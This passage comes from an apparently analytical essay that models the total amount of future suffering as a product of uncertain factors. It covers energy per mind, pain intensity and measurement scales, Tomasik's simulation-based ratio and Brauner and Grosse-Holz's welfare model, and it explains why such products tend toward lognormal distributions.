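The table spans nearly eight orders of magnitude. A civilization that can harvest whole stars would probably have better chips than those of 2022, so the bottom half of the table is more relevant to large futures. That still leaves about four orders of magnitude between a brain and the most efficient computer. Small animals widen the range because their brains draw far less than 20 watts, though some modelers offset this by weighting minds by neuron count.

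Whatever figure a modeler picks, f and d must be based on the same measure of power. Newberry's Earth supports 11 billion people on 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or about 15 million watts each. If f includes all the sunlight, d must be based on 15 million watts per person, which makes it tiny. If f includes only the power that reaches people's brains, d must be based on 20 watts per person. Either measure works, but combining the first f with the second d would overstate the number of people by a factor of about 770,000.

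Speed raises a similar problem. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Suppose a mind runs a thousand times faster than a brain and uses a thousand times the power. If we count suffering in years as the mind experiences them, it counts as a thousand minds and its suffering per watt is the same as the brain's. If we count clock years, it counts as one mind and its suffering per watt is a thousandth of the brain's. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents raised the clock-time view as a possible limit on how much digital minds could matter.

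It may be unclear how many minds a computer is running. Caviola and Saad considered including a rule for telling one digital mind from two, but left it out after struggling to find a suitable one. One respondent thought language models might have small amounts of experience scattered across a vast number of brief moments. Another wondered whether all the computers running the AI model Claude might share a single experience. Counting a data center as one mind instead of a million lowers d by a factor of a million, and total suffering stays the same only if i rises by the same factor.

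It is even harder to estimate how much of their time minds would spend suffering. Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative on balance ten years after the first one is created. Of the 52 people who answered, 20 percent expected it to be negative, and the average answer was slightly above neutral. Optimists argued that developers would have commercial reasons to build contented minds, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own distress. Pessimists expected developers to optimize for usefulness and ignore welfare, and feared that training by reward and punishment could be painful. But these answers are about happiness minus suffering, while d includes only suffering. A population could be happy on balance and still suffer a tenth of the time. If minds could suffer anywhere from a thousandth of the time to nearly all of it, that adds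 three orders of magnitude of uncertainty to the four from energy use, for a total of about seven in d, even for human-like minds on hardware at least as efficient as a brain.

An upper bound on d would be the largest number of suffering minds that any possible hardware could run on one watt. Shulman's comparison includes pain-optimized hardware, which he called "dolorium". By default, he expected equally optimized hardware to produce as much pleasure. Dolorium sets a ceiling on d × i, so it gives a ceiling on d only once a modeler has fixed the intensity, i.

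Knutsson's reply shows how hard it would be to put a number on this ceiling. A popular candidate for a unit of pain is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. It is unclear what a machine would have to do to produce one, and a machine designed to produce as many as possible might seem to us to exploit the measure without suffering especially badly. Knutsson also asks whether "optimized" refers to what physics allows or to what people are likely to build. The distinction makes a large difference to the model because hardware optimized for pain would exist only if somebody wanted to cause pain. Where suffering is a by-product of work or research, d × i could be many orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

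### Intensity

We know more about intensity, because people can describe their own pain. Most surveys ask for a rating from 0 to 10. Taken literally, that scale makes the worst possible pain only ten times as bad as a mild one. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue that the real range of valence (how good or bad an experience feels) is much wider. They hypothesize that the most intense pains and pleasures people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and are common enough to matter for policy. The opposing view, which they call "constrained valence", is that the range is at most tenfold or that anything beyond it is negligibly rare.

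In a 2019 online survey, people recalled their most painful and second most painful experiences and said how many times worse the worst one was. They then did the same for pleasure. The survey received 110 responses, of which 97 remained after removing 13 that bots had probably written. For both pain and pleasure, 77 of these gave a clear, consistent ratio. The median was 2 in each case, so half of these respondents described their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

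Inferring a range of 100 from a ratio of 2 requires an extra assumption. Seven doublings make 128, so the hypothesis holds if the whole range of experience spans at least seven steps as large as the gap between a typical person's top two memories. That sounds plausible, but the survey didn't include a comparison between people's worst pain and their mildest. A large gap is also least surprising between the top two, because extreme values tend to be further apart than ordinary ones.

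Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and compared the simulated ratios with the survey's answers about pleasure. The answers fit better when the experiences came from a lognormal distribution than when they came from a normal one. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which removed any information about how large the ratios were. With the lognormal they used (σ = 1), a person with 1,000 memories would typically find the top one only about 1.2 times as intense as the second, far below the survey's median of 2. Either experience varies even more than the simulation assumed, or people exaggerate when asked for such ratios. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that exaggeration and faulty memory could have affected the answers, and they call for a larger survey.

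The other main source of evidence is cluster headaches, which are attacks of severe head pain that last from 15 minutes to a few hours. In *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021), 1,604 patients rated an attack at 9.7 out of 10 on average. Those who had also experienced labor rated that pain 7.2, and those who had had kidney stones rated them 6.9. But 72 percent of the patients gave cluster headaches exactly 10, the highest rating possible, so the pain may exceed that of labor by more than the one-third difference in average ratings.

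Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that the scale has a "kink". Equal steps may mean roughly equal differences in intensity up to about 8 or 9, with another tenfold range or more squeezed in above that. In their own survey, 86 percent of respondents described a larger ratio between their two worst pains than their slider ratings implied. The instructions for one cluster-headache scale define a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who built an index of insect stings from personal experience, judged ten honey bee stings equal to one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal to one bullet ant sting. These are personal impressions of how the scales work, not independent measurements of intensity.

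A third piece of evidence concerns how often attacks happen. Qualia Computing's *Cluster Headache Frequency Follows a Long-Tail Distribution* (2019) analyzed a survey with 371 responses, of which 270 gave a usable number of attacks per year. The median was 70, but the top 20 percent of respondents accounted for about 83 percent of all attacks. The answers looked roughly lognormal. The respondents came from online patient groups, which probably attract people with frequent attacks, and a few answers were implausible, including one of 25,000 attacks a year. More importantly, having more attacks raises the share of time a person spends in pain, which belongs in d, so counting it in i as well would count it twice.

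Other arguments support a narrower range of intensity. The philosopher Michael Plant argues that strong feelings use energy, so evolution should have made pain only as intense as it had to be to change our behavior. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that several dangers might occur at once and each needs to add to the total pain, so the capacity for pain would have to be far greater than everyday life requires. This is possible, but it doesn't establish a hundredfold range. Overall, the range is probably wider than tenfold, but how much wider is uncertain.

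Because i is an average over all the suffering in one future, it may vary less than a hundredfold between futures even if the hypothesis is right. Suppose 1 percent of suffering time is a hundred times as bad as the reference and the rest is at the reference level. Then i is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1, or about 2. For i to approach 100, almost all the suffering would have to be extreme. This could happen in a future where someone causes pain on purpose, but it is less likely where suffering is a side effect of many different activities.

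Digital minds might have a capacity for welfare outside the human range. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to "super-beneficiaries" with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds and questioned whether "a thousand times" means anything here. Others saw no reason why the limits of human biology should apply to machines. Some of the extra capacity could come from speed, which is counted in d, so only more intense experience would raise i. For human-like minds, i is probably uncertain by about two orders of magnitude. Minds designed to feel more intensely could add another three or more.

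### Can we multiply by intensity?

Multiplying by intensity, i, assumes that one pain can be, say, ten times as bad as another. This requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-meter plank is twice as long as a one-meter plank in any unit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero in Celsius is arbitrary. If pain ratings give only an order, an 8 is worse than a 2, but nobody can say how many times worse.

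The choice of scale for rating suffering can reverse a comparison between two futures. Suppose ten people suffer for a year at level 2 in one future, and two people suffer for a year at level 8 in another. Multiplying gives 20 and 16, so the first future is worse. If the ratings only give an order, we could just as well square them, since squaring keeps them in the same order. The totals become 40 and 128, and the second future is worse. Moving the zero also makes the second future worse, since subtracting 1 from each original rating gives totals of 10 and 14.

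Many researchers think that ratings from 0 to 10 show only order, not the size of the differences. Plant disagrees, arguing that people naturally treat the steps as equal because that makes it easiest to understand one another. But in a pilot survey by his organization, the Happier Lives Institute, only 56 percent of participants said they used the scale that way. The survey concerned life satisfaction, and ratings of pain may work differently.

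Pains might also differ too much in kind to be measured on one scale. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If so, a toothache can be compared with grief, but the factor model still needs a zero and a unit. The zero is easier to set, because most of us can recognize a state without pain.

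Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a thought experiment to define the unit of measurement. A person starts with no pain, the pain increases very slowly, and each difference the person notices counts as one step. Someone with a greater capacity for pain would count more steps before losing consciousness or ceasing to notice any change. They use this to argue that having a wide range of experience is a real fact about a person, not just a result of the units chosen.

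The thought experiment doesn't produce a ratio scale unless every step adds the same amount of pain, and there is reason to think the steps grow. With many sensations, people notice a change only when the stimulus increases by a certain percentage. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that this might be true of pain itself. Suppose each noticeable step makes pain 5 percent more intense. A hundredfold increase would then take about 94 steps, and a ten-thousandfold increase would take only twice as many. Counting steps would therefore measure the logarithm of intensity, and multiplying a number of minds by a logarithm doesn't give total suffering.

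Trade-offs between severity and duration are more promising. If you would accept up to ten hours of one pain to avoid an hour of another, then the second is ten times as bad for you. This defines i in terms of time, as the formula requires, and health economists already use similar questions to value illnesses. We can also check the answers for consistency. Someone who would accept up to ten hours of headache to avoid an hour of toothache, and up to ten hours of toothache to avoid an hour of kidney stone pain, should accept up to a hundred hours of headache to avoid an hour of kidney stone pain. If people's answers pass checks like this, their choices behave like a ratio scale, whether or not pain has natural units.

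The ratios can change with duration. Health economists have found that some people would live with a severe illness for a limited time but would rather be dead than endure it for longer. To such a person, ten years of the illness is more than ten times as bad as one year, so no single value of i fits. People also disagree about these trade-offs, and an average can hide the disagreement. Researchers cannot ask future digital minds which trade-offs they would accept.

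Trade-offs also mix facts with values. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld holds that when suffering becomes four times as intense, preventing it becomes more than four times as urgent. A modeler who shares this view would give severe pain a higher i than someone who counts only how it feels, so the two could agree about every experience in a future and still calculate different totals. The writer Magnus Vinding goes further and holds that no amount of mild suffering could be as bad as a single case of extreme suffering. No finite value of i can express that, but a modeler could set a threshold for extreme suffering, count only the minds above it in d, and use i for differences among them. The total would then leave out all milder suffering.

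## What answers have people got by putting numbers in?

Few people have calculated a final number this way, and those who have were mostly estimating something other than total suffering. The most explicit attempt is Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), which compares reducing suffering by helping beings in the next century or two with reducing it by trying to influence the far future. His answer is a ratio between the two, not an amount of suffering, but he gets it by combining uncertain factors, some of which resemble those in S.

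One of his short-term examples is replacing a lawn with gravel so that fewer insects live and die there. His far-future example is spreading the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems because the simulated animals would suffer. Each would affect both the short term and the far future, but he ignores this to keep the comparison simple.

### Tomasik's model

Tomasik measures minds in "sents". He defines sentience as the morally relevant complexity of a mental life, and one sent-year is the amount in a year of a typical human life. If a fly has 0.01 sents, a hundred years of fly experience make one sent-year. Sent-years include happy and neutral experience as well as suffering, which is one reason the model can't give a value for S.

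The model has five quantities. Tomasik calls the last three T, D and F, but those letters would clash with the ones in S.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Present sentience: the sent-years on Earth over the next century or two |
| N | Future sentience: the sent-years of computation that a civilization at our stage will go on to run, on average |
| m | Intensity multiple: how much more it matters to influence an average future sent-year than a present one |
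| q | Discount on influence: how much harder it is to help a being in the far future than one alive soon |
| h | The share of N spent simulating planets like ours, just before they colonize space |

N roughly combines resources, sentient share and duration. The multiple m is close to intensity, i, but it also covers how much control we could have over a digital mind's experiences.

The last quantity, h, comes from an argument by Bostrom (2001) in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* He concluded that at least one of three things is true: our species will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations almost never simulate their own evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Tomasik asks what follows for altruists if some civilizations run such simulations, so that many copies of us exist and each believes it lives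 on the original Earth.

To derive the ratio, start with one real planet. Its civilization will run N sent-years of computation, and h × N of those will simulate planets at our stage. Each such planet contains E sent-years, so there are hN/E simulated planets for every real one. (This assumes that civilizations simulate each kind of planet in proportion to how common it is.)

The people on the simulated planets reason as we do and make the same choices. If we replace lawns with gravel, so do they. A short-term action therefore does good in proportion to E on every planet, real or simulated:

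E × (1 + hN/E) = E + hN

A far-future action pays off only on the real planet. Simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least as large, so Tomasik assumes that most simulations stop long before a far future begins. On the real planet, the action can affect N sent-years, each of which matters m times as much, with the discount q. The good it does is N × m × q. Dividing this by the short-term total, and then dividing top and bottom by N, gives

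far-future benefit / short-term benefit = m × q / (E/N + h)

Tomasik illustrates this with a small example in which N is 6.5 times E and there are three simulated Earths for each real one. The far future contains 6.5 times as much sentience as the present, but only one of the four Earths has a far future. The ratio is therefore (6.5/4) × m × q, or about 1.6 × m × q. He gets the same formula by treating himself as one person picked at random from all four Earths, with a one-in-four chance of being on the real one.

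### Why the size of the future drops out

If h is zero, the ratio is m × q × N/E, so a larger future makes far-future action look better without limit. But if civilizations spend a fixed share of their computation on planets like ours, doubling N also doubles the number of copies of us, and the two effects cancel.

Tomasik suggests that E/N may be less than 10^-30. If h is 10^-6, the bottom of the fraction is 10^-6 plus 10^-30, which is practically 10^-6. Making the future a trillion times larger reduces the second term to 10^-42 and leaves the answer practically unchanged. N matters only when h is about as small as E/N or smaller. When h is much larger, the ratio stays close to its maximum of m × q / h, and even differences as large as those between Newberry's counts of future lives have almost no effect on it.

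### Putting in the numbers

Tomasik sets q at 10^-3, the product of two guesses. The first, about 0.1, reflects how often far-future actions backfire. Someone might see a 75 percent chance that an action will soon reduce wild-animal populations and a 25 percent chance that it will do the opposite, a net advantage of 50 percentage points. On many far-future questions, Tomasik would be only about 53 percent confident, a net advantage of 6 points. The second guess, 0.01, allows for later generations or advanced AI overriding whatever we achieve.

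For m, he chooses 10^4. He reaches this by supposing that an expected 0.01 percent of future sent-years are 10^8 times as intense as average experience on Earth. If the rest are ordinary, m is

0.0001 × 10^8 + 0.9999 × 1 ≈ 10,001

One ten-thousandth of the experience supplies 99.99 percent of the total. If that fraction were only a hundred times as intense as ordinary experience, the minimum range Gómez-Emilsson and Percy give for human pain, m would be 1.01. No evidence from human pain supports a figure of 10^8 times, so the multiple depends almost entirely on minds that someone builds to feel far more than any animal does. Because the 0.01 percent is an expected value, it could be an average over many futures that contain no such minds and a few that contain a great many.

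His value for h, 10^-6, has a similar origin. He supposes that about 10^-4 of all sent-years go to simulations of ancestors, for example because there is a 0.05 percent chance that posthumans devote 20 percent of their sent-years to them. Only 1 percent of those simulations would cover the period just before space colonization. With these inputs,

10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7

Far-future action comes out ten million times better. Without simulations, and with N at 10^30 times E, the same m and q would give 10^31, so including simulations lowers the result by 24 orders of magnitude. Tomasik still thinks it premature to conclude that far-future action is better, because other plausible inputs could bring the result below 1.

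Tomasik says he set his inputs closer to their means than to their medians, so they are generally higher than the medians he would consider reasonable. This suits a comparison of expected values, but it also means 10^7 doesn't describe a typical future. In most futures, m might be close to 1 and h far below 10^-6.

### Changing one input at a time

The least certain input is h. Tomasik writes that the share of computing spent on simulating planets like ours could be close to 100 percent or below 10^-15. Because m × q is 10, the ratio is 10/h across this whole range.

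| Case | m | q | h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's inputs | 10^4 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^7 |
| Highest h | 10^4 | 10^-3 | 1 | 10 |
| Lowest h | 10^4 | 10^-3 | 10^-15 | 10^16 |
| No unusually intense experience | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^3 |
| No unusually intense experience, and higher h | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 0.1 |

Varying h alone changes the answer by fifteen orders of magnitude, yet far-future action always comes out ahead. But the second row combines values that contradict each other. If h is 1, all future computation simulates planets like ours, leaving no computation that could be 10^8 times as intense. Then m falls to about 1 and the ratio to 10^-3, which favors short-term action by a factor of a thousand. The usual way to test a model, changing one input while holding the others fixed, doesn't show that m depends on h.

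Tomasik says the argument needs only a modest probability that we are in a simulation, even 0.01 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that h is 10^-6 and a 99 percent chance that it is zero, the average h is 10^-8 and the ratio rises to 10^9. That is a hundred times his original answer but far below 10^31.

This reply depends on a disputed view about decisions. Someone who counts only her own effects could reason that she has a 99 percent chance of living in a world without simulations, where the far future is at stake, and that nothing she does in the short term could matter as much. Tomasik concedes that this reasoning might work for a person who considers herself just one of her copies. He thinks she should instead count what all of them achieve, because her reasoning determines what they all do. The answers under the two views differ by about 22 orders of magnitude in this example,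 more than any choice of h between 1 and 10^-15 could produce.

Other objections affect the inputs directly. If most simulations continue into a simulated space age, the stage before colonization might contain only 10^-20 of their sentience. Then h would be about 10^-20, and the ratio would be 10^21. Tomasik answers that the same resources can run more short simulations than long ones, and that the period before colonization should interest simulators because so much depends on it. He guesses that h is probably no lower than 10^-15 or 10^-20, since at least a few civilizations would value such simulations for their own sake.

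Tomasik worries most about the objection that preventing suffering inside a simulation may free computing power for more simulations. Suppose each simulated Earth has 10,000 sent-years of wild-animal experience for each human sent-year, and its people reduce this to 1,000. If the simulators have a fixed amount of computing power for such planets and use all the freed power to run more of them, they can run 9.991 times as many. Every 10,000 sent-years of wild-animal experience would then become 9,991, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percent instead of the intended 90 percent. This would make short-term action about a thousand times less valuable and raise the ratio from 10^7 to 10^10. Tomasik points out that simulators might need only a limited number of simulations, or might use the spare power for something that involves less suffering.

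### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's extrapolation

An input to a ratio of this kind can change the size of the answer but not its sign, whereas an input to a model that subtracts suffering from happiness can change both. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, built a model of the second kind to see whether it would be good or bad if humanity as we know it settled other planets along with farmed and wild animals, leaving out digital minds.

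They start from today's populations. For each human, there are 3 or 4 farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They expect these ratios to fall. They think the average human life is probably good and the average farmed animal's life probably bad. They are much less sure about wild animals, but most of these are small and die young, often painfully, so the total may well be negative.

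To add all this up, they had to decide how much a beetle counts compared with a person, and they tried two rules. When they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, the future came out good overall, because happy humans dominated the total. When they used the square root of the number of neurons, it came out bad, because suffering wild animals dominated.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report the sign of each result but not its size. They also list, without values, the inputs in which they have low confidence:

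- the moral weight of insects
- the probability that humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives
- the future number of insects for each human
- the average welfare of humans and of insects

They say that changing these could flip the sign again.

A simplified version shows how the flip happens. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* quotes MacAskill's figures of 50,000 neurons for a beetle and 80 billion for a human. One person therefore equals 1.6 million beetles if lives are weighted by neuron count, but only about 1,265 if they are weighted by the square root of neuron count. Suppose that all insects are beetles, that each human life is worth +1, and that each insect life is worth −1 before weighting.

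| Insects per person | Net welfare per person, by neuron count | Net welfare per person, by square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.999 | +0.2 |
| 100,000 | +0.94 | −78 |
| 100 million | −62 | −79,000 |

The two rules give different signs only when there are between about 1,265 and 1.6 million insects per person. At today's ratios, both give a negative answer in this version. The neuron-count rule gives a positive answer only if the modeler assumes that settlers take far fewer insects with them, that insects' lives are much closer to neutral than ours, or that people will eventually improve those lives.

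In a model that counts only suffering, the choice of rule could still change the size of the result, but not its sign. Switching from neuron count to its square root would multiply the beetles' contribution to S by 1,265 and leave any human contribution unchanged.

### An estimate of suffering created and relieved

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz come closer to estimating suffering itself. They ask whether a spacefaring humanity would create more "disvalue", which includes suffering, than it relieved. They consider only the resources that people spend on altruistic or deliberately harmful goals, and they guess that harmful spending will be 1/40, or 2.5 percent, of altruistic spending.

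On the other side, they guess that there is a 20 percent chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection. In that case, they suppose, altruists would use a quarter of their resources to relieve existing disvalue. This gives

0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5 percent

If a unit of resources can relieve as much disvalue as it could create, humanity would relieve twice as much disvalue as it created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs "wild guesses" and treat the ratio of two as an upper bound, because there might not be enough existing disvalue for altruists to spend a quarter of their resources relieving it.

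A factor of two is a small margin for guesses like these. If the 20 percent chance were 10 percent, or the altruists' advantage were 20 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, humanity would create slightly more disvalue than it relieved. The estimate also leaves out suffering that people cause unintentionally, for example by running digital workers that feel pain. Suppose selfish projects used ten times the resources in the estimate and caused suffering a hundredth as efficiently as deliberate cruelty. They would add 10 percentage points to the disvalue created, bringing it to 12.5 percent, compared with 5 percent relieved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern for such workers could prevent most of their suffering with little loss of productivity. If so, the result depends on how many of the workers' owners have that concern.

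### Why there are so few estimates of suffering itself

Most other models of the long-term future calculate something else. Newberry counts lives. Sittler, in *The expected value of the long-term future*, models the future's value to clarify what arguments for prioritizing it assume. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* examines the conditions under which human welfare would make up most of the total. Published estimates of total future suffering that fill in all five factors are very hard to find.

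One reason may be that people who build these models usually want to know whether the future is worth protecting, which also requires an estimate of happiness. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance. A strong form of this ignorance would make reducing existential risk less cost-effective than giving to certain global health charities.

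Estimating S avoids the problem of sign, but its size is still uncertain. Because S is a product, the input with the widest range contributes most to that uncertainty. That input is R, which spans thirty orders of magnitude, compared with about eleven for f and seven for d. Finding out whether anyone will ever leave the Solar System would therefore narrow the estimate of S far more than a perfect scale for measuring pain would.

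## Why do products of uncertain factors tend toward a lognormal distribution?

Logarithms make it easier to see how the ranges for each factor combine, because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, since 1,000 is 10^3, and each further order of magnitude adds 1. In the worked example, the logarithms of R, f, d, i and T are 24, −3, −2.3, 0 and 9. They add up to 27.7, and 10^27.7 is about 5 × 10^27, the same result as multiplying the factors.

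In the version of that example with 243 equally likely combinations, each factor was a tenth of the guess, equal to it or ten times it, so it adds −1, 0 or +1 to the logarithm of the total. Only one of the 243 combinations adds 5, because all five factors have to be high. But 51 combinations add nothing, since a high factor can cancel a low one in many ways. Each factor alone has a flat distribution, yet their sum already has a bell shape:

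| Orders of magnitude above the original answer | Share of the 243 combinations | Share under a lognormal with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0.1% |

(The last column rounds each outcome to the nearest order of magnitude. The lower half of the distribution mirrors the upper half.)

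The central limit theorem (CLT) explains the match. It states that the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a normal distribution, under conditions discussed below, even if the quantities themselves do not. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so if that sum is roughly normal, the product is by definition roughly lognormal. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, summarizes the proof as "Take logs and use CLT".

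### How people found the pattern

Francis Galton (1879), in *The Geometric Mean*, complained that statisticians were using the normal curve where it made no sense. The curve is symmetric, so if some people are more than twice the average height, it implies that others could have negative heights. Galton thought that many social quantities grow in proportion to their size, as when a large business earns more than a small one in a good year. At his suggestion, the mathematician Donald McAlister derived a law of error for such cases, now called the lognormal distribution.

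In 1931, Robert Gibrat applied the same idea to incomes, firms and cities. If chance events change an income by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, many such events should make incomes lognormal. Akhundjanov and Toda (2020), in *Is Gibrat's 'Economic Inequality' Lognormal?*, found that Gibrat had judged the fit by eye and that a distribution with a power-law tail fits most of his data sets better. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes the now well-established view that most of the income distribution is roughly lognormal, while the top 2 to 3 percent follow a power law.

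Multiplication plausibly explains air pollution data. The Texas notes describe a pollutant's concentration as the result of successive dilutions. Each time smoke mixes with cleaner air, its concentration falls to some fraction of what it was, and the fractions multiply. In 364 days of measurements from Los Angeles, a standard pollution index was roughly lognormal with a median of about 110. About two-thirds of days should fall between 73 and 165, the median divided and multiplied by 1.5.

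Researchers have since found roughly lognormal distributions in mineral deposits, the incubation periods of diseases, the abundance of species and much else. Most of these are far narrower than any plausible distribution for future suffering. Their spread, σ, is usually between about 0.3 and 1.1, or less than half an order of magnitude. These examples show that lognormals are common, but they provide little evidence about a quantity that might vary by a factor of a trillion.

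A lognormal shape also doesn't prove that multiplication produced it. *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* (2013) shows that as more terms are added, sums of some positive quantities look lognormal before they look normal. S is defined as a product, but it is still an open question whether its factors meet the theorem's conditions.

### Spread, median and mean

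The spread σ is the standard deviation of a quantity's natural logarithm. About two-thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the middle of a normal curve. When independent quantities are added, the squares of their standard deviations add too, so for a product of five independent factors

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + σ₅²

If the factors are lognormal, the median of the product is the product of their medians, and the mean is

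mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose each of the five factors is lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude (σ = 2.303 in natural logarithms). The squared spreads add up to 5, so the product's spread is √5, or about 2.24 orders of magnitude. This is less than half of the 5 orders that adding the spreads directly would give, because the factors are rarely all high or all low together. In natural logarithms, the product has σ = 5.15 and σ² = 26.5, so its mean is e^13.25 times its median, or about 570,000 times.

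If the median is 5 × 10^27 person-years, as in the worked example, the mean, or expected amount of suffering, is about 2.9 × 10^33. The mean lies σ/2, or 2.57, standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so the chance of reaching it is only about 0.5 percent.

Koolen (2023), in *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale*, illustrates the same gap with a betting game. A player starts with $1 and plays 1,000 rounds. In each round, the player's money has a 90 percent chance of growing by a tenth and a 10 percent chance of falling to a quarter of its value. On average, a round multiplies the money by 1.015, so the expected payoff is about $3 million. But the average logarithm of the multiplier is negative, and the chance of finishing with at least the original dollar is about 1 in 27,000.

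### Where the mean's weight lies

An outcome contributes to the mean in proportion to its size times its probability. In the five-factor example, an outcome one order of magnitude above the median is ten times as large and only about 10 percent less likely, so it contributes about nine times as much as the median outcome. Each further order of magnitude multiplies the size by ten but reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. From 11 to 12 orders above the median, the probability falls about tenfold, which cancels the gain in size, and beyond that contributions shrink.

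| Orders of magnitude above the median | Likelihood relative to the median | Contribution to the mean relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 8,200 |
| 11.5 | 0.000002 | 570,000 |
| 15 | 2 × 10^-10 | 170,000 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^-18 | 420 |

(The table compares equal steps on the logarithmic scale.)

The general formula comes from the same multiplication. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an outcome's logarithm exceeds the middle. Its likelihood is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and its size is the median times e^(σz). Relative to the median, it contributes

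e^(−z²/2) × e^(σz) = e^(σ²/2) × e^(−(z − σ)²/2)

The last term is the original bell curve, shifted to center on z = σ. Shifting a curve doesn't change the area under it, so the contributions add up to the mean, which is e^(σ²/2) times the median. The largest contributions come from outcomes around e^(σ²) times the median.

In the example, e^(σ²) is about 3 × 10^11. Half of the expected suffering comes from futures with more than that many times the median suffering, and their combined probability is about 1 in 8 million. The most likely way to reach that level is for every factor to be about 200 times its median. The civilization would then have 2 × 10^26 watts, half the Sun's output, and use a fifth of it to run feeling minds. Each watt spent on those minds would support one suffering mind, whose suffering would be 200 times as intense as the reference, and this would continue for 200 billion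 years.

This makes the mean hard to estimate by simulation. *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page from Clark University, says that simulated averages of a product fluctuate greatly until there are enough trials to sample the rare events properly. In the five-factor example, a simulation with a million draws has about a 12 percent chance of including any futures beyond the 11.5-order point. Simulations that include none give, on average, half the true mean.

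### Why the approximation is worst in the far tail

The formula for the mean is exact if every factor is lognormal. If the factors have other distributions, the product is only approximately lognormal, and the error in the mean can be large. For the 243 combinations, the lognormal's probabilities in the first table are off by at most about 0.6 percentage points, but its mean is about 6,900 times the median, while the true mean is 693 times the median. The lognormal's mean depends mainly on outcomes around 7.7 orders of magnitude above the median, and no combination is more than 5 orders of magnitude above it.

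Young (2009), in *Line element stretching*, works through a simpler case, in which each of N factors either multiplies or divides the total by a number α, with equal chances. The true mean is ((α + 1/α)/2)^N, and the lognormal formula gives e^(N(ln α)²/2). For α = 2, these are 1.25^N and about 1.27^N, so the approximation is good for a handful of factors. For α = 10, each factor has a spread of one order of magnitude, as in the five-factor example. The true mean for five such factors is about 3,300, but the formula gives about 570,000.

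More factors would make this worse. With ten factors instead of five, the formula overstates the mean by a factor of about 30,000 instead of 170. The central limit theorem describes outcomes within a few standard deviations of the middle, and that range widens with the square root of N. The outcomes that contribute most to the mean move away from the middle in proportion to N, so they end up outside that range. Shalizi (2009) writes in *How the Distributions Got Their Tails* that the center of the distribution becomes lognormal much faster than the tails.

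A modeler who knows fairly little about the factors can therefore trust the lognormal for statements such as "the total is probably within three orders of magnitude of the median," but would also need to know the shape of each factor's tail to trust it for the mean.

### Do the factors of S meet the conditions?

The theorem's conditions apply to the logarithms of the factors. Each logarithm needs a finite variance (the square of its standard deviation), which means that its tails must not be too heavy, as *Limit Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Vectors* explains. Even factors with very heavy tails can meet this condition, because taking logarithms shrinks extreme values. Suppose the chance that a factor exceeds x is 1/x, for every x above 1. Its mean is infinite, but the variance of its natural logarithm is 1. With many such factors, the center of the product's distribution would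 still become lognormal, even though the product's mean would be infinite.

Factors that can be zero are a bigger problem, because zero has no logarithm. In another of Young's examples, each factor is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The product of ten such factors is 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and zero otherwise, which is nothing like a lognormal. A modeler who thinks some futures contain no suffering can assign those futures a separate probability and use a lognormal for the rest.

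The factors must also be at most weakly dependent. Dependence between a few neighboring factors in a long list matters little, but if ruling values move f, d and i together, the three behave more like one factor and their squared spreads no longer simply add. There must be enough factors, too. Five were plenty in the first table, where the logarithm of each factor had a symmetric distribution, but more are needed when those distributions are lopsided. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann refers to "many" factors but names only a few. Splitting these into smaller factors doesn't change the distribution of their product, and it gives a reason to expect a lognormal only if the smaller factors vary independently.

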